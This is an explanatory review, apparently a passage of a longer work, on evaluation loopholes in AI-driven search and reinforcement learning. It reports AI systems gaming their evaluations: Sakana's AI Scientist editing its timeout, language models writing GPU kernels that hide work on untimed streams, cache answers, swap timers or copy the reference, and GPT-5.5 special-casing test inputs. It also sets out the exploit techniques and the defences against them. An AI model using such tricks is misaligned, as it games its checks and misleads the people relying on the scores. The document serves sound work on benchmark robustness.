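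The usual compromise is to run longer tests as fewer candidates remain. In *Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions*, Chavarro Polania (2026) started with two-minute runs of twelve recipes and ended with 12-hour runs. The whole procedure took 169.2 GPU-hours, including 144 for the 12-hour runs. Giving 12-hour runs to all nine recipes that had repeated tests at ten minutes would have taken 432 GPU-hours. Without those extra runs, though, nobody knows whether the shorter tests eliminated a slow starter that would have won.

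There is also evidence that short tests can be good enough. Campero Jurado and colleagues ran 11 AutoML frameworks on 104 tasks with limits of 5, 10, 30 and 60 minutes, and the rankings at different limits correlated above 0.96. AutoGluon came first at every limit. Frameworks that search slowly changed rank the most. GAMA, which evolves its models, had an average rank of 7.85 at 60 minutes and was 1.46 places lower at five minutes, when it may not have had time to score even its first generation.

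This result is compatible with Chavarro Polania's because a framework, unlike a fixed recipe, can adapt to its time limit. AutoGluon, for instance, skips some models or cuts their training short when time is short. Averaging over 104 tasks also hides reversals on individual tasks. Campero Jurado and colleagues found more variation when they compared rankings task by task, especially at five minutes. A short limit therefore seems safer for choosing between whole AutoML packages than between training recipes.

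### Who enforces the limit

A fixed limit only works if candidates can't change it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, published a small search loop in which an AI agent improves the training code of a language model overnight. The agent edits the code, trains for five minutes, checks the validation bits per byte, keeps or discards the change, and starts again. That makes about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. There are three files that matter:

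- `program.md` contains the instructions to the agent, which a human writes.
- `train.py` contains the model and the training loop, and is the only file the agent may edit.
- `prepare.py` contains the data handling, the evaluation function and fixed constants, and is off limits to the agent.

Karpathy fixed the training time rather than the number of steps so that experiments would be comparable whatever the agent changed, including model size. The loop then finds the best model that a particular machine can train in five minutes. The drawback, noted in the repository's introduction, is that people with different hardware can't compare their results.

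Two walk-throughs of the code, *karpathy/autoresearch* and *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026), agree on how the limit works. The limit, 300 seconds, is a constant in `prepare.py`, which is protected. But `train.py` imports the constant, tracks the training time and stops when the time is up. Because the agent may edit `train.py`, it could delete the check or change how the code counts the seconds without touching `prepare.py`.

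The protected file has no technical protection either. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which uses Karpathy's loop as its template, describes the evaluation file as "frozen", but in the original repository only an instruction to the agent protects it. Karpathy even recommends switching off the agent's permission checks so that it can work unattended. *karpathy/autoresearch* concludes that the instruction is enough, at least with Claude as the agent. That may be true, but it is one reader's impression, not a test result. Each run's log ends with a training time, but `train.py` prints that too. A user could check it with a timer in a separate program.

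The AI Scientist is a Sakana AI system that uses language models to devise machine-learning experiments, write and run the code, and write a paper about the results. In one case in 2024, according to Sakana AI, the experiments hit the time limit and the system "simply tried to modify its own code to extend the timeout period". The company described this as one of several surprising attempts by the system to increase its chance of success, and recommended running it in a sandbox (an isolated environment).

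Readers who examined the released code thought that "its own code" meant an experiment script, not the program that controlled the system. The system's task was to edit this script, which a separate runner then executed. In the released version, the time limit is in the runner, where the system can't change it. But the lines in Sakana AI's screenshot use a variable that appears in the experiment scripts and not in the runner's time limit, so the limit was probably in the script that the system had been asked to edit. The released prompts contain no instruction to leave the limit alone. The limit's original location can't be confirmed, because none of the released scripts contains such a limit and the screenshot seems to come from an earlier version.

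If the reply is right, as seems more likely than not, the incident is poor evidence that AI systems try to escape human control. But the candidate still set a condition of its own evaluation, because the experiment's time limit depended on code it supplied. A longer limit would have let a slow experiment finish when a rival's might have been cut off. Whoever is right about the screenshot, the remedy is to put the limit in the runner, as the released version does. A year and a half later, autoresearch also had its time limit in the editable file.

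Even a limit that candidates can't edit may fail if it measures the wrong thing. Some programs that GenProg evolved stayed under a limit on CPU time by sleeping forever. CPU time includes only the seconds the processor spends on a program, and a sleeping program uses almost none. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped these programs.

### Comparing search methods on equal budgets

The choice of what to count also matters when researchers compare whole search methods. Here each method is a candidate, and the researcher is the evaluator. Researchers usually give every method the same number of proposals, often in a single run.

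*Evolution or Illusion?* by Oved and colleagues found that the ranking of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve changed with the budget. They ran each method from 40 separate starts per task, with 200 proposals per start, and used the logs to calculate its expected best score at any smaller budget. On a task of planning cheap data transfers between cloud providers, EvoX went from last to first. With a single start, it averaged 1.19, behind OpenEvolve with 1.33 and AdaEvolve with 1.50. With the best of 40 starts, it scored 1.82, ahead of AdaEvolve with 1.59 and OpenEvolve with 1.52.

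A method's results also depend on how it divides its proposals among separate starts. On a task about scheduling LLM requests, with about 800 proposals in total, EvoX did best with four starts of 196 proposals each, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 starts of 22 each. A researcher who gives both methods the same split will handicap at least one of them, even though their totals are equal.

A larger budget also gives the search more chances to find a flaw in the evaluator. On a third task, scheduling database transactions, AdaEvolve's score rose from 4,766 with one start to 21,277 with 40. Its best program scheduled one transaction out of every hundred and dropped the rest, and the evaluator didn't check that the schedule was complete. Only two of the 40 starts produced this trick, so a study with a single start would probably have missed it.

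All of these comparisons counted proposals, but LLM providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word), and some proposals use more tokens than others. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) counted the tokens in 600 logged runs of the same three methods. A proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and the task. On one task, AdaEvolve used 1.9 times as many tokens per proposal as another method. Token use is a side effect of how a method works, because showing the LLM more of the method's earlier programs makes the prompts longer.

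The gap was wider between these methods and plain sampling, in which the LLM writes each program from the task description alone. Each sample used 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, so a comparison with equal numbers of proposals gave the evolutionary methods nearly six times as many tokens. With equal tokens, and with programs that exploited the evaluator removed, evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 pairings of a method with a task. In the other three, all on Heilbronn's triangle problem in geometry, it won by 23% to 28%.

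Oved and colleagues' figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the advantage of evolutionary search is often an artifact of how computation is counted. With the exploits removed, evolution's average lead was 9% when they counted proposals and 7% when they counted tokens. Even when they counted proposals, the lead was 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairings. Removing the exploits made far more difference than changing the unit. In the transaction task, AdaEvolve's best score was about five times that of sampling with either unit, and the lead fell to 2% once schedules had to be complete. The token comparison may also be a little unfair to evolution, since it stopped at a budget where evolution was still improving and sampling mostly was not.

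Counting tokens made a larger practical difference in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave several methods 600,000 tokens per problem, about four dollars' worth, on 40 programming-contest problems, and registered their predictions before the main runs. ShinkaEvolve, which puts earlier programs from its store into each prompt, could test only 27 programs per problem on this budget and scored 1,402 points. Plain sampling tested 96 and had a close score of 1,426. A simpler method did much better than both, scoring 1,560 with 54 programs tested. It wrote a program, revised it a few times in response to the test results, and then started afresh.

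ShinkaEvolve's high token use per program explains only part of its poor result. Even with twice the tokens, it stayed 108 points behind FlashEvolve, Xu and colleagues' own method, which suggests that it also improved less with each test. Xu and colleagues ran their own adaptation of ShinkaEvolve with default settings, so its developers might have got better results. But FlashEvolve did no better than the simple revise-and-restart method, which makes it less likely that the comparison favoured the researchers' own design.

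Equal token budgets don't account for the computation used to run the programs. This matters little when a test takes seconds. But if each test were a five-minute training run, as in autoresearch, 96 programs would need eight hours of GPU time, and 27 would need two and a quarter. A budget in tokens alone would then favour methods that write many programs using few tokens each and rely on the evaluator to identify the good ones.

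## How running time and workload are measured

When a search loop looks for faster code, running time is the score as well as a limit on the test. The evaluator times each candidate, usually by running the candidate's code in the same process as the timer. That lets the code affect what the timer counts and how much work the test involves.

Most reported cases involve GPU kernels, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, describe as the low-level programs that carry out parallel computations on graphics hardware. Multiplying two matrices inside a neural network is a typical job for a kernel. Few engineers can write fast ones, so many groups now use language models for it. A common testing ground is KernelBench, a set of 250 problems. Each problem comes with a reference program written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and the candidate has to produce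 the same output sooner. If the output is correct, the candidate's speedup is

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T_{\text{measured}}}.$$

### Streams and event timers

A program on a computer's main processor puts jobs for the GPU in a queue and carries on without waiting for them to finish. In CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs, such a queue is called a stream. The GPU runs the jobs in one stream in order, but jobs in different streams can run at the same time.

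A stopwatch on the main processor could therefore stop before the GPU has finished. Evaluators use events instead, which are markers in a stream. The GPU records the time when it reaches each marker. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, show how KernelBench used them:

1. Put a start event in the main stream.
2. Call the candidate, which queues its work.
3. Put an end event in the main stream.
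4. Wait until the whole GPU has finished.

The running time is the time between the two events. This is accurate if all the candidate's work goes into the main stream. If the candidate creates a second stream and puts the work there, the main stream is empty between the two events, so the GPU reaches the end event almost immediately. Step 4 waits for the hidden work, so the output is complete when the evaluator checks it, but by then the end time is already recorded.

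Suppose a kernel takes 10 milliseconds (ms) from start to finish, the same as the reference, but 9 ms of its work happens on a stream without a timer. The measured time is 1 ms, so the kernel scores a tenfold speedup. Its real speedup is 1, and the condition gain is 9. Anyone who installed the kernel would still wait 10 ms. More generally, if a kernel really takes time $T$ and hides a fraction $f$ of it, then

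$$\text{speedup} = \frac{T_{\text{reference}}}{T} \times \frac{1}{1-f}.$$

The first factor is the kernel's real improvement, and the second comes from how the kernel is measured. Hiding half the work from the measurement doubles the score, and hiding 99% multiplies it by 100. A kernel that hides no work and runs in half the time scores only 2, so a loop that keeps the top scorers would drop it in favour of one that hides 99% of its work and is no faster.

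Li and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained a language model to write kernels, using speedup as the reward. In their initial version, 82 of 250 generated implementations used extra streams to look faster than they were, producing an apparent overall speedup of 18 times, which they call entirely artificial. After closing this and other loopholes, they reported a mean speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42.

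This gain, like any condition gain, doesn't average out over repeats, so even Li and colleagues' careful timing procedure would not have exposed it. They test each candidate for 30 minutes on its own GPU, which allows tens of thousands of runs or more. If the speedup is above 3, they check it on a second GPU and accept it only if the two results differ by less than 10%.

### Postponed work, cached results and replaced timers

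A candidate can also use lazy evaluation to postpone its work until the timer has stopped. It returns an object that looks like a PyTorch tensor (an array of numbers) but contains only the inputs and instructions for the calculation, so the timed call ends almost immediately. The calculation runs when the evaluator later compares the object with the correct answer, and the result is right. According to Li and colleagues, users of their published code spotted this method.

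Caching instead moves the work to before the timer starts. Evaluators typically check a kernel's output first, then average many timed runs. If those runs reuse the inputs from the check, a candidate can compute the answer once during the check, store it, and return a copy on each timed run. Some of Li and colleagues' candidates recognised inputs by their memory address, so they returned stale answers when new data appeared at an old address. A few of these answers still passed because the correctness check allowed small errors.

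In a contest described in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, caching results cut one entrant's measured time by a factor of about 25. The task was to compute eigenvectors, a standard matrix calculation, for batches of matrices on an NVIDIA B200 GPU. The entry that cached its results scored 1.203 ms and briefly led the contest. The entrant's fastest version without caching took 29.9 ms and would not have won.

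The most direct method is to replace the timer. Python lets running code swap one function for another, so a candidate can replace the function that computes elapsed time with one that returns a small number. This counts as editing the evaluator, whereas streams, lazy evaluation and caching change the measurement as a side effect of how the candidate is built. Write-protecting the evaluator's files wouldn't prevent the swap, because it happens in memory.

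Some of these faults may be accidents. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a candidate that used a CUDA graph, a feature that records a series of GPU jobs so that a program can replay them with little overhead. The recording took place on one stream, but the candidate's kernel ran on another. The kernel did its work once, during the recording, and left correct results in the output. The recording was empty, so each timed replay did nothing and took almost no time. An experienced programmer could make the same mistake.

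### Smaller workloads

A candidate can also run faster by doing less work than the task requires. KernelBench problems specify sizes, such as the batch size (how many inputs the kernel processes together) and the dimensions of the matrices. Li and colleagues found generated code that reduced these values. Multiplying two $N \times N$ matrices in the usual way takes about $2N^3$ operations, so halving $N$ cuts the work to an eighth. They told the model to keep the sizes unchanged, but an evaluator can enforce this by supplying the sizes itself and checking the output's shape, as SOL-ExecBench does.

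Other kernels could skip part of their output and still pass because of how memory was reused. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) reports that KernelBench ran the reference program just before the candidate, whose output could then land in the memory the reference had just used. That memory still held the right answer, so a kernel that wrote only part of its output would pass if that part was correct. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the candidate first. The kernel-writing experiments in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) keep the original order but hold on to the reference's memory until the check is over, so the candidate can't receive it.

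One KernelBench problem asks for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so the correct output was always identical to the input. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5's kernel checked whether the input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged, for a speedup of 374 times. Every candidate received the same inputs, so this is overfitting to the tests, not a candidate setting the conditions of its own evaluation. In response, they added hidden tests with larger, smaller and negative inputs.

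The benchmark designer's choice of workload can also distort scores. KernelBench's original ReLU problem took 0.013 ms on an H100 GPU, so little time that the fixed time needed to start a kernel could obscure differences in quality. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, reports that the developers enlarged this problem until it took about 7 ms and aimed for 1 to 15 ms on all the simpler problems.

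### Fake kernels in Kevin and the GPT-5 study

Two other projects that trained language models to write kernels mostly found a different kind of cheating. Baronio and colleagues' model, Kevin, learned from several rounds of feedback on each kernel. In early experiments with a small model, the generated code often copied the PyTorch reference, inherited its methods, or wrapped a broken kernel in code that switched to PyTorch when the kernel failed. A stronger model wrote real kernels for simple operations but left the computationally heavy ones, such as convolutions, to PyTorch.

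Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, list six tricks:

- calling the PyTorch operation directly;
- passing PyTorch's result through a kernel that only copies it;
- using a kernel to add zeros or multiply by ones;
- running a kernel and ignoring its output;
- putting the kernel in a branch that never runs;
- defining a kernel and never calling it.

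In all these cases the measured time is correct. A copy of the reference takes as long as the reference, so its speedup is 1. There is no condition gain. The fault is that the scoring also gives credit to programs that contain no useful new kernel.

Kevin's reward formula shows why training could favour such copies. A correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speedup, and an incorrect one scored zero. A copy of the reference therefore scored 1.3, while a working kernel that wasn't a copy but ran at half the reference's speed scored 0.8. For a model that could rarely write a correct kernel, copying was the easiest way to get any reward, and each rewarded copy made further copying more likely. Baronio and colleagues give a similar explanation, and their first remedy was to start from a more capable model.

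Neither project reports timer tricks. In the GPT-5 study, this may be partly because the reward levels off at 1. Under Tehrani and colleagues' formula, a correct kernel earns 0.55 for matching the baseline, 0.77 for a twofold speedup, and just under 1 for a tenfold speedup, so faking a tenfold speedup would earn less than twice the reward for matching the baseline. But Kevin's reward had no such ceiling, and Kevin trained on much the same problems as CUDA-L1, where a third of the implementations hid work on extra streams. Kevin's shorter training may explain the difference, or perhaps nobody checked for this. The source-code checks that Baronio and colleagues describe search for PyTorch calls and fallback code, and would not catch an extra stream.

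Fake kernels need separate checks. Tehrani and colleagues first trace the code to see whether the main program can reach a kernel. A kernel in a branch that never runs would pass this check, so they also have GPT-5 read the code. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes a system that runs the candidate and rejects it if no kernel executes. This would catch a kernel in an unused branch, but not one that only copies data.

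### Matching fixes to exploits

Lin and colleagues at NVIDIA provide the most detailed count of exploits. They had AI agents write optimised programs for the 235 problems in their benchmark, SOL-ExecBench, which come from 124 AI models. Their checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The table shows what the checks caught and the main fix for each exploit.

| Exploit | Submissions | Fix |
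|---|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision | 259 | Allow smaller errors in the output |
| Replaced timing function | 134 | Compare the function's memory address before and after the run |
| Work on an unwatched stream | 100 | Wait for all streams before stopping the clock, or ban extra streams |
| Cached output | 67 | Use fresh inputs at new memory addresses for every timed run |
| Rarer tricks, such as hiding work in extra threads | 29 | Count threads, repeat the correctness check on random inputs, and have an LLM read the code |

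These are detected cases, so the true rate may be higher, but some flags may be mistaken. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after their stricter tests. Both models flagged the same six as cheating, but a manual review found that two of the six were legitimate. Those two used fixed loop lengths suited to the problem's size, which is standard practice among CUDA programmers.

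Li and colleagues wait for the candidate's other streams to finish before recording the end time. This preserves the benefit of legitimate parallel work, but the evaluator must track every stream the candidate has created. Lin and colleagues instead banned extra streams, and their evaluator also makes the whole GPU finish its work to catch hidden jobs.

SOL-ExecBench copies the inputs before each timed run and shifts their memory addresses by 256 bytes to prevent caching, so a candidate can't use an address to recognise data it has seen before. Lin's and Li's groups both guard against lazy evaluation by checking that the output is an ordinary PyTorch tensor. Li's group also requires the tensor to have its own memory, which an unfinished result lacks.

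None of these fixes fully separates the candidate from the timer. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) does this by installing the kernel in a complete system that serves a language model and timing the system's replies from another process. Hidden work then either delays the reply or leaves the kernel's output unfinished when the next step needs it, which makes the model less accurate. A stale cached answer also causes errors in later steps. However, a small improvement in one kernel is presumably harder to detect in the speed of a whole system.

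These precautions also apply beyond NVIDIA hardware. *CANN Bench* (2026) lists cached outputs, lazy outputs and altered timers among the exploits it guards against on neural processing units (NPUs), another type of AI chip.

### Times that are physically impossible

Evaluators can also check results without knowing how a candidate might have cheated. A chip can do only so many operations per second and move only so much data, so no kernel can run faster than

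$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\ \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{peak bytes per second}}\right).$$

Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the minimum running time for multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices in a 16-bit format on an H100. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.138 ms. Moving the data needs only 0.029 ms. If a kernel's measured time is below 0.138 ms, something is wrong.

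This check catches only extreme cases. Lin and colleagues point out that a program can be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum. Such a program could hide nine tenths of its running time, and its measured time would still be above the minimum. In the earlier example, the false time of 1 ms would look suspicious only if the minimum were above 1 ms.

The limit can also flag legitimate kernels. One CUDA-L1 kernel multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on the diagonal. The PyTorch reference did a full matrix multiplication, including the zeros, while the new kernel scaled each row by one number and was 64 times as fast. A minimum time based on the reference's operation count could make this speedup look impossible. Lin and colleagues' tool calculates limits from tensors' shapes, not their values, so it can miss such simplifications.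 They treat a time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the limit.

Live contests combine several of these checks. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe a system that checks contest entries for AMD chips using fixed rules, physical limits and an LLM reviewer. After the system was introduced, the share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998). These figures come from comparing two periods, not from an experiment, and they exclude undetected exploits. Still, the drop of almost 90% suggests that the known exploits had become much less attractive.

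### What the fixes cost

Banning extra streams also rules out some honest optimisations, such as running independent parts of a calculation on separate streams, which can save time. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the ban may leave candidates unable to match the optimised program that SOL-ExecBench compares them with. They accept this because kernels for large language models usually keep the GPU busy anyway and gain little from extra streams. That trade is reasonable for their benchmark but poor for a user whose workload consists of many small independent jobs.

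Other safeguards can also penalize legitimate programs. SOL-ExecBench relies on PyTorch's memory manager, which can put programs that don't use PyTorch at a disadvantage on problems that need more than half the GPU's memory. Kevin's evaluator gave zero reward to any code containing the Python keywords `try`, `except` or `pass`, all of which have innocent uses.

### Lower precision

The most common exploit in SOL-ExecBench is also the most debatable. GPUs calculate faster with shorter numbers, so agents converted 32-bit numbers to 16 bits, did the calculation, and converted the result back. The timer correctly records a real speedup, but the answer is slightly less accurate. Excluding these 259 cases lowers the share of rejected submissions from 14.5% to about 8%.

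Lin and colleagues accept that some problems don't need all 32 bits, and they allow lower precision if the inputs and outputs keep matching types and the errors stay within tight tolerances. Whether a kernel counts as cheating therefore depends largely on the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues' basic check for 32-bit problems allows errors of about 0.001. Rounding a number to the common 16-bit format FP16 changes it by at most about 0.05%, so a single rounding passes easily, and a kernel fails only if errors build up during the calculation.

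The reference program should have the same freedom. NVIDIA's recent chips offer a mode called TF32, which keeps 19 of each input's 32 bits in matrix multiplications and can make them up to eight times as fast. PyTorch users can turn it on with one line of code, but KernelBench's reference ran without it. When Zhang and colleagues turned it on for the reference and added their hidden tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were on average slower than the reference.

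The change of reference had the most effect on problems that chain several operations together, where it cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88 before the hidden tests removed anything. But when Zhang and colleagues reran these problems in a 16-bit format, for which PyTorch uses the fast circuits by default, GPT-5.5 achieved a speedup of 1.63. The model could therefore write kernels faster than the reference when both used the same precision. Lower precision is legitimate if users can accept the rounding errors and the reference can use it too. If users need full 32-bit accuracy, the tolerance has to be tight enough to reject anything less.

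## Episode length and early termination

An agent in reinforcement learning can change the length of its own evaluation, because its behaviour often determines how many steps an episode has. A simulated walker that falls over ends its episode at once, while one that wanders about continues until the time limit. The states that end an episode are called terminal states, and a policy controls the length of its episodes by reaching, avoiding or delaying them.

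Sometimes episode length is what the designer wants to measure. If the task is to balance a pole, a policy that keeps it up for longer is a better policy. In other tasks, a policy can raise its score by making the episode longer or shorter without getting better at the task. Episode length is then a condition that the candidate sets, usually as a side effect of its behaviour, although a language model that writes a reward function may also write the termination rule.

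### The sign of the per-step reward

Suppose an agent receives a reward $c$ on every step and a bonus $B$ if it finishes its task. Without discounting, an episode that finishes after $T$ steps has a return of

$$cT + B.$$

Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step and a 500-point bonus for finishing, with a time limit of 1,000 steps. An agent that finishes at step 100 earns 100 + 500 = 600 points. An agent that loiters until the time limit earns 1,000, so training favours loitering. If the designer wanted to compare policies over 100 steps, the loitering agent would score only 100, and its other 900 points are condition gain. Finishing at step 100 would earn more than loitering only if the bonus were above 900 points.

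Now let the reward be −1 per step and the bonus for finishing 50. Finishing at step 100 earns −100 + 50 = −50. An agent that fails at step 5, for instance by driving off a cliff, earns −5, which is more than the agent that finishes. Finishing would earn more only if the bonus exceeded 95.

In a task with episodes, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best, though designers often add one without expecting it to matter. The constant is added at every step, so its total depends on the length of the episode, which depends on the policy. In a task that never ends, the constant changes every policy's discounted return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that earlier work on shifting rewards had overlooked this effect in tasks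 with episodes.

### Survival bias and termination bias

The problem is harder to see when the agent learns its reward from demonstrations, because nobody chooses the sign of each reward directly. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell an expert's steps from the agent's. The discriminator outputs the probability $D$ that a step came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward for steps with a higher $D$. Two common formulas for the reward are $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and $\log D$, which is never positive.

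Neither formula applies after an episode ends, and most implementations treat all later rewards as zero. Zero is the lowest possible reward under the positive formula and the highest under the negative one. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls the resulting faults survival bias, where the agent prolongs the episode to collect more reward, and termination bias, where it ends the episode early to avoid further penalties.

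*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows survival bias in a task with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. With the positive formula, the step from 1 to 2 gives a reward of about 0.3, the step to the goal about 0.48, and the step back about zero, because the expert never takes it. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of about 0.77 and the detour has 1.06, so the agent gets more of the learned reward by taking the detour than by copying the expert.

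*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turned this example into a pair of tests. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+, so the agent should keep going, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so it should stop at once. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour in EarlyTerm−. A third succeeded in EarlyTerm− but failed in EarlyTerm+. All three had demonstrations from an optimal expert, and the tasks are too small for difficulty to explain the failures.

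A researcher who tested only one kind of task could easily mistake such a bias for skill. Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrated this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. They used an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward and the agent had no information about the expert. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Its total reward depended only on the number of steps it lasted, which is a fairly good guide to performance on Hopper.

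The same positive formula failed completely when a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations.

### What happens after the end

One remedy is to assign the correct value to the time after an episode ends. In theory, an agent that reaches a terminal state enters an absorbing state, which it never leaves, and the designer or the learning algorithm can assign a reward to each step there.

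In the worked examples, suppose the per-step reward continues until step 1,000 whatever happens. With +1 per step, finishing now earns 1,500 and loitering earns 1,000. With −1 per step, finishing earns −950 and failing earns −1,000. In both cases the difference equals the bonus, because the per-step rewards no longer depend on the agent's behaviour. But finishing at step 900 earns as much as finishing at step 100, so a designer who cares about speed has to reward it separately.

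Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator learn the absorbing state's reward from the demonstrations. If the expert reaches that state quickly and stays there, the discriminator classifies being there as expert behaviour and gives it a high reward. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned to imitate its human demonstrators.

The method has trouble when an episode can end in several ways. Its implementation sends every ending to the same absorbing state, so the discriminator can't use that state to distinguish reaching the goal from dying. Jena and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, including one where opening any of four doors ended the episode but only the red door counted as success. Both the method and the negative formula learned inferior policies in the worlds with more than one kind of ending. A separate absorbing state for each kind of ending might help,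 but someone would have to label the endings.

Jena and colleagues' remedy is a reward that can be positive or negative, $\log D - \log(1-D)$. Their argument assumes a perfect discriminator that gives $+R$ for each expert step and $-R$ for any other. An agent that loops must then alternate between gains and losses, and it always earns less than one that finishes. If the rewards are $R$ and zero instead, looping forever earns more at any discount factor above about 0.618, and most applications use values close to 1.

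This remedy failed badly in other tasks. Wang and Li tested all three formulas on simulated robots in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021). The table shows results for one of their learning algorithms. A score of 1 roughly matches the expert.

| Task | Always positive | Always negative | Either sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.101 | 1.104 | 1.105 |
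| Reacher | 0.913 | 0.887 | 0.912 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.966 | 0.020 | 0.324 |
| Hopper | 1.007 | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| Walker2d | 1.069 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Ant | 1.101 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

The three formulas did about equally well in the standard versions of HalfCheetah and Reacher, where nothing the robot does can end an episode early. Only the positive formula worked reliably in the other four tasks, where a fall or a bad posture ends the episode. This suggests that the formulas differed mainly in how they affected episode length.

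Kostrikov and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the failure of the either-sign reward. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the clumsy agent, so almost every step earns a negative reward and the agent learns to end the episode. Jena and colleagues show which behaviour has the highest return once the discriminator is perfect, but an agent may never reach that stage.

Survival bias probably contributed to the positive formula's success in these tasks, since it happened to suit robots that need to stay upright. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained discriminator reached only a third of the expert's score on Hopper. For comparing imitation methods, it is probably safest to run every episode for the same number of steps, even if the robot falls early.

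### Shaping rewards and the last state

Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping. These rewards can give the agent an incentive to prolong the episode. One simulated cyclist, rewarded for progress towards its goal, learned to ride in circles to collect the reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a rough estimate of how promising it is, and the agent receives an extra reward of

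$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Moving to a better state earns a reward and moving back costs about as much, so circling gains nothing.

This cancellation needs a next step, and the last state of an episode has none. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the shaping rewards over an episode that runs from $s_0$ to $s_N$. Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

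$$U_\Phi = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0),$$

where $U$ is the original return and $U_\Phi$ the return with shaping. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does. But the agent's actions affect both where and when the episode ends, so $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ can change which policy is best.

Grześ gives an example in which an agent chooses between two terminal states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent starts from a state with zero potential, so with shaping the options are worth $1000\gamma$ and $100+10\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, these values are 990 and about 110, so the agent picks the state with no real reward.

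The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. The options are then worth 0 and 100, as they should be. A state that ends one episode can keep its usual potential in another episode that passes through it. Grześ had earlier suggested removing the shaping reward from the last step instead, but this only moves the problem one step back, to differences in potential between the states just before the end.

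Setting the terminal potential to zero also corrects for a constant added to every reward. Müller and Kudenko note that adding $c$ to each reward is equivalent to shaping with the constant potential $\Phi = c/(\gamma-1)$. If the terminal potential is zero, the shaping reward for the last step becomes $c/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted value of receiving $c$ on every step forever, so the agent loses none of the added reward by ending early. For $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the shaping reward for the last step is 100.

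Such a large final reward can still disrupt learning. Müller and Kudenko warn that early in training, an agent may seek out any terminal state, good or bad, or avoid all terminal states if $c$ is negative. The best policy is unchanged, but the agent may take longer to find it.

### Time limits that are not endings

An episode can end because the robot falls or because it reaches a time limit. After a fall, the robot can earn no more reward, but a robot that is walking well at the time limit could have continued. The designer may have set the limit only to save computing time.

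Suppose a walker earns +1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$. If it can walk forever, every state is worth 100. If the learning algorithm treats reaching a time limit as a fall, a state one step before the limit appears to be worth only 1. Unless the agent observes the time, it can't distinguish this state from the same posture early in the episode, so it receives contradictory estimates of the posture's value.

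How to handle a time limit depends on whether it is part of the task. If it is, as in a timed race, nothing after the limit counts, and the agent should be able to see how much time remains. If the limit is only a convenience, the algorithm should add $\gamma V(s')$ to the last reward, where $V(s')$ is the estimated value of the state in which the episode was cut off. It should add nothing after a real ending. Code that uses a single "done" flag for both cutoffs and real endings can't distinguish between them.

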